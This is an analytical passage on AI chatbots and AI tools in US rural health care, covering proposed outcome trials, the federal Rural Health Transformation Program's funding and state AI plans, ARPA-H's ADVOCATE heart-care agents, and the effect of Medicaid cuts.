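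How much harm a ban would do depends on what people would do instead. Most would probably go back to searching the web, and in Bean's study people who did that chose the right level of care as often as those with a chatbot. Judging by the evidence on 2024 models, a ban would have done little harm to people's decisions about where to go for care. It may well do more harm with today's models, and could do still more to someone in Luohe. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since AI answers now appear inside ordinary search results.

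The two views are compatible, since a government can treat chatbot use as a reason to hire clinicians and still allow the chatbots. Deciding what to require of the chatbots is harder. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest safety tests before release, as for medical devices, and say that a chatbot should at least be shown to recognise emergencies. OpenAI argues that requiring data on every possible disease is neither feasible nor necessary. A test limited to emergencies would largely meet that objection, provided that it used several formats and real people.

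### What is known about patients' health

None of this research followed people without a doctor to see whether using a chatbot improved their health. Bean and colleagues came closest in their choice of control group, but their patients were imaginary. In the Gallup survey, 22% of users said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 11% said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Users can't report illnesses that a chatbot missed and they still don't know about.

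A trial could encourage a randomly chosen group of people without a regular clinician to ask a chatbot first, and leave the others to do what they usually do. Nobody would lose access to anything they already had, although the researchers would have to step in if they learned that someone was in danger. After several months, the researchers could compare the two groups on hospital stays, deaths and how soon people with serious illnesses began treatment.

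The main difficulty is that many people in the second group would use a chatbot anyway. If 80% of the encouraged group and 30% of the second group did, the difference in outcomes between the groups would be only half the chatbot's effect on the people whom the encouragement persuaded. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants, and the Kenyan researchers already thought they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events.

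Few health services could recruit that many people, but more than 40 million people a day ask OpenAI's chatbot about health. OpenAI could survey a random sample of them a few weeks after a conversation about symptoms, asking whether they saw a clinician, what the clinician found, and whether they could have seen one. The survey would miss people who had died or become too ill to reply, so OpenAI would also need permission to check medical records. The results would show how often the chatbot wrongly reassured people, and whether those people could have seen a doctor.

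## The US government's plan to bring AI to rural health care

Senior US officials are promoting AI as an answer to the shortage of clinicians in rural America, and states are spending federal money on it. The law that provides the money also cuts Medicaid, which many rural clinics and hospitals depend on, so the federal government partly decides what care rural patients would get without AI.

### What officials have proposed

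Mehmet Oz heads the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that oversees federal health insurance. At an event on mental health and addiction in February 2026, he said that AI avatars would be "the best way to help some of these communities". According to NPR's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026), Oz thought AI could multiply doctors' reach at least fivefold without burning them out. He also suggested that robots could scan pregnant women and tell the doctor whether the baby was well, without the doctor seeing the image.

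Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told senators that AI nurses could give rural patients "concierge care" (Zionts and Tahir, 2026, *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*). According to PBS's headline on his testimony, he said that an AI nurse diagnoses as well as any doctor.

CMS later told NPR that Oz was talking about tools that extend the reach of licensed clinicians without replacing them, and that it supports evidence-based AI under clinical oversight. That is hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase. A doctor who now spends 20 minutes on each patient would have four, so the software would have to do most of the work. By comparison, Akido's street doctors went from about 200 patients each to about 350. A doctor who never sees the ultrasound image also cannot catch a mistake in the software's reading of it.

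### How the rural fund works

The money comes from the Rural Health Transformation Program, which Congress added to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in July 2025. CMS distributes $10 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, or about $180 a year for each of the roughly 56 million people living in areas it classes as rural or borderline rural.

KFF's *A Closer Look at the $50 Billion Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025, updated September 2026) explains how the program divides its money among the states. Half goes to the states in equal shares. A quarter depends on measures of need, such as rural population and hospitals' unpaid care. Most of the rest depends on how CMS rates a state's plans and on whether the state adopts policies the administration favors, such as bringing back the Presidential Fitness Test in schools.

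All 50 states won funding, but the amounts do not closely follow need. Texas has about 30 times as many rural residents as New Jersey but got less than twice as much in the first year, or $66 per rural resident compared with New Jersey's $1,069. CMS announced the second year's awards on 9 November 2026, nine days late. Awards still ranged from under $100 per rural resident in twelve states to over $500 in eight, according to KFF's *Second-Year Rural Health Fund Awards Per Rural Resident Continue to Vary Widely* (2026).

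States can choose among eleven kinds of spending, three of which concern technology. They can also pay to recruit clinicians, who must commit to serving rural areas for at least five years. But no more than 15% of an award can go to paying providers for care, and states cannot use it to top up Medicaid payments or rescue a struggling hospital.

Maine had planned to use some of its share to help pay for treating low-income people without insurance. Federal officials refused, according to KFF Health News' *Rural Health Payout*. "It was not our decision," said Lisa Letourneau, a senior adviser at the state's health department.

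### What the states plan to do with AI

Most states have included AI in their plans, according to *Evolving tools* (2026) by the National Rural Health Association, which represents rural hospitals and clinics. Zionts and Tahir reviewed the plans and found many proposals to use AI for paperwork, such as writing up visits, coding bills and requesting insurers' approval. Washington State wants software that recovers money it is owed.

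Other proposals affect patients directly. Mississippi wants algorithms to guide ambulance crews' decisions on triage, routing and treatment. North Dakota's plan mentions using AI to detect early signs of chronic disease, and New Hampshire's mentions using it to identify patients at high risk of harm from their medicines. Some states would fund tools that suggest diagnoses to clinicians. Utah is interested in paying for AI prescription renewals, which it already allows under a state waiver.

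Zionts and Tahir did not count how many projects involve diagnosis or triage and how many involve paperwork. The difference matters because a triage program that misses a stroke can kill a patient, while a wrong billing code costs money. Most of the diagnostic proposals they describe would advise a clinician, which is very different from Oz's avatars.

Some of the technology is at an early stage. Louisiana invited companies to propose new tools and received more than 200 pitches, each asking for $250,000 to $3 million (Tribble, 2026, *States Bet Big on Rural Health Startups, With a Silicon Valley Twist*). Jordan Everson of Georgetown University, who used to work in the health department's technology office, told Zionts and Tahir that rural organisations run a "pretty high" risk of signing contracts they will regret. Several states are using their awards to set up groups that help clinics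 choose and monitor AI tools.

### What states must report

CMS requires annual and quarterly reports on spending and progress, but in August 2026 it had no reporting requirements specific to AI. A spokesperson said the agency was working on a form for states' overall progress and outcomes. KFF found that CMS would release the progress reports only on request.

Many states' applications mention tracking only how widely clinics adopt AI. In its funding for AI note-taking, Vermont asks how many clinicians and patients the software serves, but not how much time it saves. Texas will require figures on cost savings, and Connecticut will track how often AI monitoring devices raise accurate alerts. Wisconsin lists patient outcomes as a possible measure.

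Under these rules, a state could report success because 200 clinics installed a diagnostic tool, even if the tool missed cancers in all of them. Abraham Pritzker, a former paramedic who works for a health data company, suggested that states count falls, emergency calls and hospital admissions. States could then compare clinics that have the tool with clinics that have not yet received it, which would be fairly easy if they introduced it in stages.

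CMS does check whether states keep their promises on the administration's favored policies. Its announcement of the second-year awards, *Trump Administration Announces $10 Billion in Second Year of Rural Health Transformation* (2026), lists the Presidential Fitness Test and nutrition courses for doctors among the factors that determined how much each state received.

### The evidence from rural areas

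*Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2025) found 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural American health care from 2010 to April 2025. Twelve were about data or research infrastructure, and 14 were about predictive models, such as those that predict which patients will return to hospital. Only two of the 14 were clinical trials, one on managing cardiovascular risk and the other on detecting pre-diabetes. None of the 26 involved generative AI, the kind that would power an avatar or an AI nurse.

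The search ended before the rural fund existed and before many current tools came out, so it shows a lack of evidence about AI in rural areas, not that AI fails there. But Brown and Davis give reasons to doubt that results from cities will apply there. Common programs for predicting sepsis and readmission vary in accuracy even between hospitals in the same system. Rural patients may differ from urban ones in age, exposures and illnesses, and a small clinic may have too few patients, and no analyst, to adjust a program for them. The tuberculosis programmes in Uganda and Manila had to set their thresholds locally, and they had thousands of X-rays to do so.

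A later review, *Improving Rural Medication Safety with AI* (2026), also found large gaps in the evidence on how AI works in rural practice and what it achieves. It called for long-term studies that track costs and patients' health.

### ARPA-H's programme for heart disease

Another federal programme asks for much stronger evidence. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding AI agents to manage heart failure and care after a heart attack. The agents would answer patients' questions, interpret data from their records and wearable devices, and start or change prescriptions without a clinician approving each one. ARPA-H wants them to do what a cardiologist could do over the phone, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

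ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) sets the rules for the ADVOCATE programme. The AI agents must pass two rounds of tests, run by an independent evaluator, before they treat patients in large studies.

| Measure | First round, synthetic data | Second round, simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy | No worse than cardiologists | No worse than cardiologists |
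| Appropriate triage | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Appropriate actions, such as prescriptions | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Serious errors | Under 5% | Under 3% |

If the error limit applies to each case, an agent that made 29 serious errors in 1,000 cases would still pass. These scores only determine which agents go on to the next stage, though that error rate would be alarming in a product on sale. Health systems will then randomly assign patients to an agent or to usual care and count hospital stays, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious harms. This would be better evidence on patients' health than Utah has asked for from any of its prescribing pilots.

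By September 2026, ARPA-H had chosen the teams. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will build competing agents, and Stanford University will build a second AI to monitor them for unsafe advice. Duke University, whose group includes rural sites, and Kaiser Permanente will run the patient studies. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is the evaluator. The agents' developers must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts. The first round of tests starts nine months into the programme, so there are no results yet.

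If the teams keep to the planned 39 months, the patient studies will end around the time CMS makes the rural fund's last awards, in late 2029. States will therefore have to choose most of their AI tools without these results. ADVOCATE's budget of up to $62.7 million is less than a third of what an average state received in the rural fund's first year.

ADVOCATE also differs from CMS's stated position on oversight. ARPA-H wants its supervisory AI to end the need for clinicians to approve each output, and argues that more autonomy will do more good where clinicians are scarce. But a doctor must first prescribe the agent, so it could help people in the nearly half of US counties without a cardiologist only if they have a primary care doctor.

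### What rural patients and clinicians say

Zionts and Tahir interviewed six people in Hot Springs, South Dakota, a city of about 3,400 where more advanced care is at least an hour's drive away. The interviewees said the biggest problem in rural health care was its cost or the long waits from staff shortages. Tara Haffner did not want AI involved in her care because she worried about mistakes. Stephanie Keller wears a smartwatch but said she had no time to chat with an AI every day. Doug Nikkila was more open to AI and suggested that it remind nursing home staff when residents need care or alert them to falls. None of those quoted asked for an AI in place of a doctor, though six people are too few to represent rural America.

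Phillip Mues, who manages technology at a hospital and clinic in Valentine, Nebraska, was the most positive. He said software that writes up visits had reduced burnout among his clinicians, and that most patients allowed it to record them. He did not expect AI to replace staff, and he thought hospitals at risk of closing probably could not save enough money with AI to stay open.

Many rural homes and clinics have slow internet connections, and some homes have none. Qian Huang, who studies rural health at East Tennessee State University, said that clinics may also lack the equipment and technical staff, and that people already doing three jobs may have no time for training. An avatar that needs a live video connection would be hardest to use where it is needed most. Putting it in a library or clinic would give some patients a connection, but they would still have to travel part of the way.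 Babyl, the telephone service in Rwanda, let people book with a short dial code, and a similar service might reach more people in rural America than an avatar would.

Carrie Henning-Smith, who co-directs a rural health research centre at the University of Minnesota, told NPR that she did not like the idea of rural people "being treated as guinea pigs". She expected a two-tier system and asked whether Oz would want an avatar treating his own family. She also said that a nurse's salary stays in town, while payments for software go elsewhere.

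### The Medicaid cuts

The law that created the rural fund reduces federal Medicaid spending by an estimated $911 billion over ten years. KFF estimates the rural share at $137 billion, so the fund would cover about 37% of it. But the fund's money comes early, while KFF calculates that 64% of the national reduction falls after the 2030 fiscal year. The table is based on the assumption that the rural cuts follow the same timing.

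| | Up to fiscal year 2030 | After 2030 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural fund awards | $50 billion | None | $50 billion |
| Estimated rural Medicaid cuts | $49 billion | $88 billion | $137 billion |

Until 2030 the fund nearly matches the cuts in size, but it cannot replace Medicaid payments for ordinary visits. States may use up to 15% of their money to pay providers, which would total at most $7.5 billion over five years. After 2030 the fund ends, apart from leftover money, and the cuts grow. KFF's estimate also leaves out other losses, such as reduced subsidies for private insurance.

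The American Hospital Association estimates that 1.8 million rural people could lose Medicaid by 2034, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). More than 190 rural hospitals, about a tenth of the total, had already closed between 2005 and early 2024. A report from June 2025, the month before the law passed, found more than 300 at immediate risk of closing, according to PBS. The cuts will therefore worsen a long-standing shortage, though nobody yet knows how many clinics will close because of them.

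In November 2026, 18 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Oz that the fund "lacks sufficient guardrails" to protect the rural hospitals most likely to close. Most of the 18 came from states whose awards had shrunk (Tribble 2026, *Democrats Demand Answers From Oz After Delay in $50B Rural Health Awards*).

### The administration's defence

The White House calls the fund the largest federal investment in rural health care in American history. Officials argue that the old model has failed, so paying more for it would not help. Oz said that rural systems designed 50 to 70 years ago no longer work as well as expected, according to ArcaMax. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration awards rural health 'transformation' grants to all 50 states* quotes an official as saying that bringing in more practitioners "is not just a matter of more money". Another official said the government had avoided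 changing what providers are paid because providers' income would drop when the fund ended.

This argument has some merit. Five years of higher pay would be a poor basis for hiring a doctor, while a new records system could remain useful after the money ends. States can also use the early money to prepare for the cuts. Besides using AI, they can recruit clinicians and get more money by letting nurse practitioners do more without a doctor. HRSA projects a surplus of nurse practitioners, so that change might improve access as much as software.

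But the Medicaid cuts will reduce providers' income just as the fund ends, which is the drop that officials said they wanted to avoid. A clinic that starts paying for an AI tool with a federal grant will have to cover the running costs itself after the grant ends, or lose the tool.

Oz has also argued that for the most vulnerable rural people, insurance is usually less of a problem than getting access to care, according to USVI News' *Medicaid Cuts Complicate New Rural Health Fund, Experts Say*. Insurance is of little use in a county with no clinic, but it also helps keep clinics open. Suppose a clinic provides 3,000 visits a year at $150 each and costs $430,000 to run, leaving a surplus of $20,000. If the patients who make 300 of those visits lose Medicaid and cannot pay, the clinic loses $45,000 and runs a deficit of $25,000. If it then closes, its insured patients lose access too.

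### Whether the alternative is no care

Mues's hospital cannot restore Medicaid, and federal officials turned down Maine's attempt to pay for care, but Congress and CMS have many more options. Oz offers avatars to communities without doctors. That shortage began long before this administration, but the administration's own law will probably make it worse.

Even if the cuts were reversed, some rural counties would still have no doctor, and in some of them the alternative to AI may be no care. But where a clinic closes because its patients lost Medicaid, it is fairer to compare AI with the care the clinic provided.

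The government could also have spent the fund's $10 billion a year on ordinary care. That is about $5,500 for each of the 1.8 million rural people who could lose Medicaid, which would pay for a lot of care. It is unclear whether AI and the fund's other projects will do more good than that care would have, and Maine's plan would have provided some evidence.
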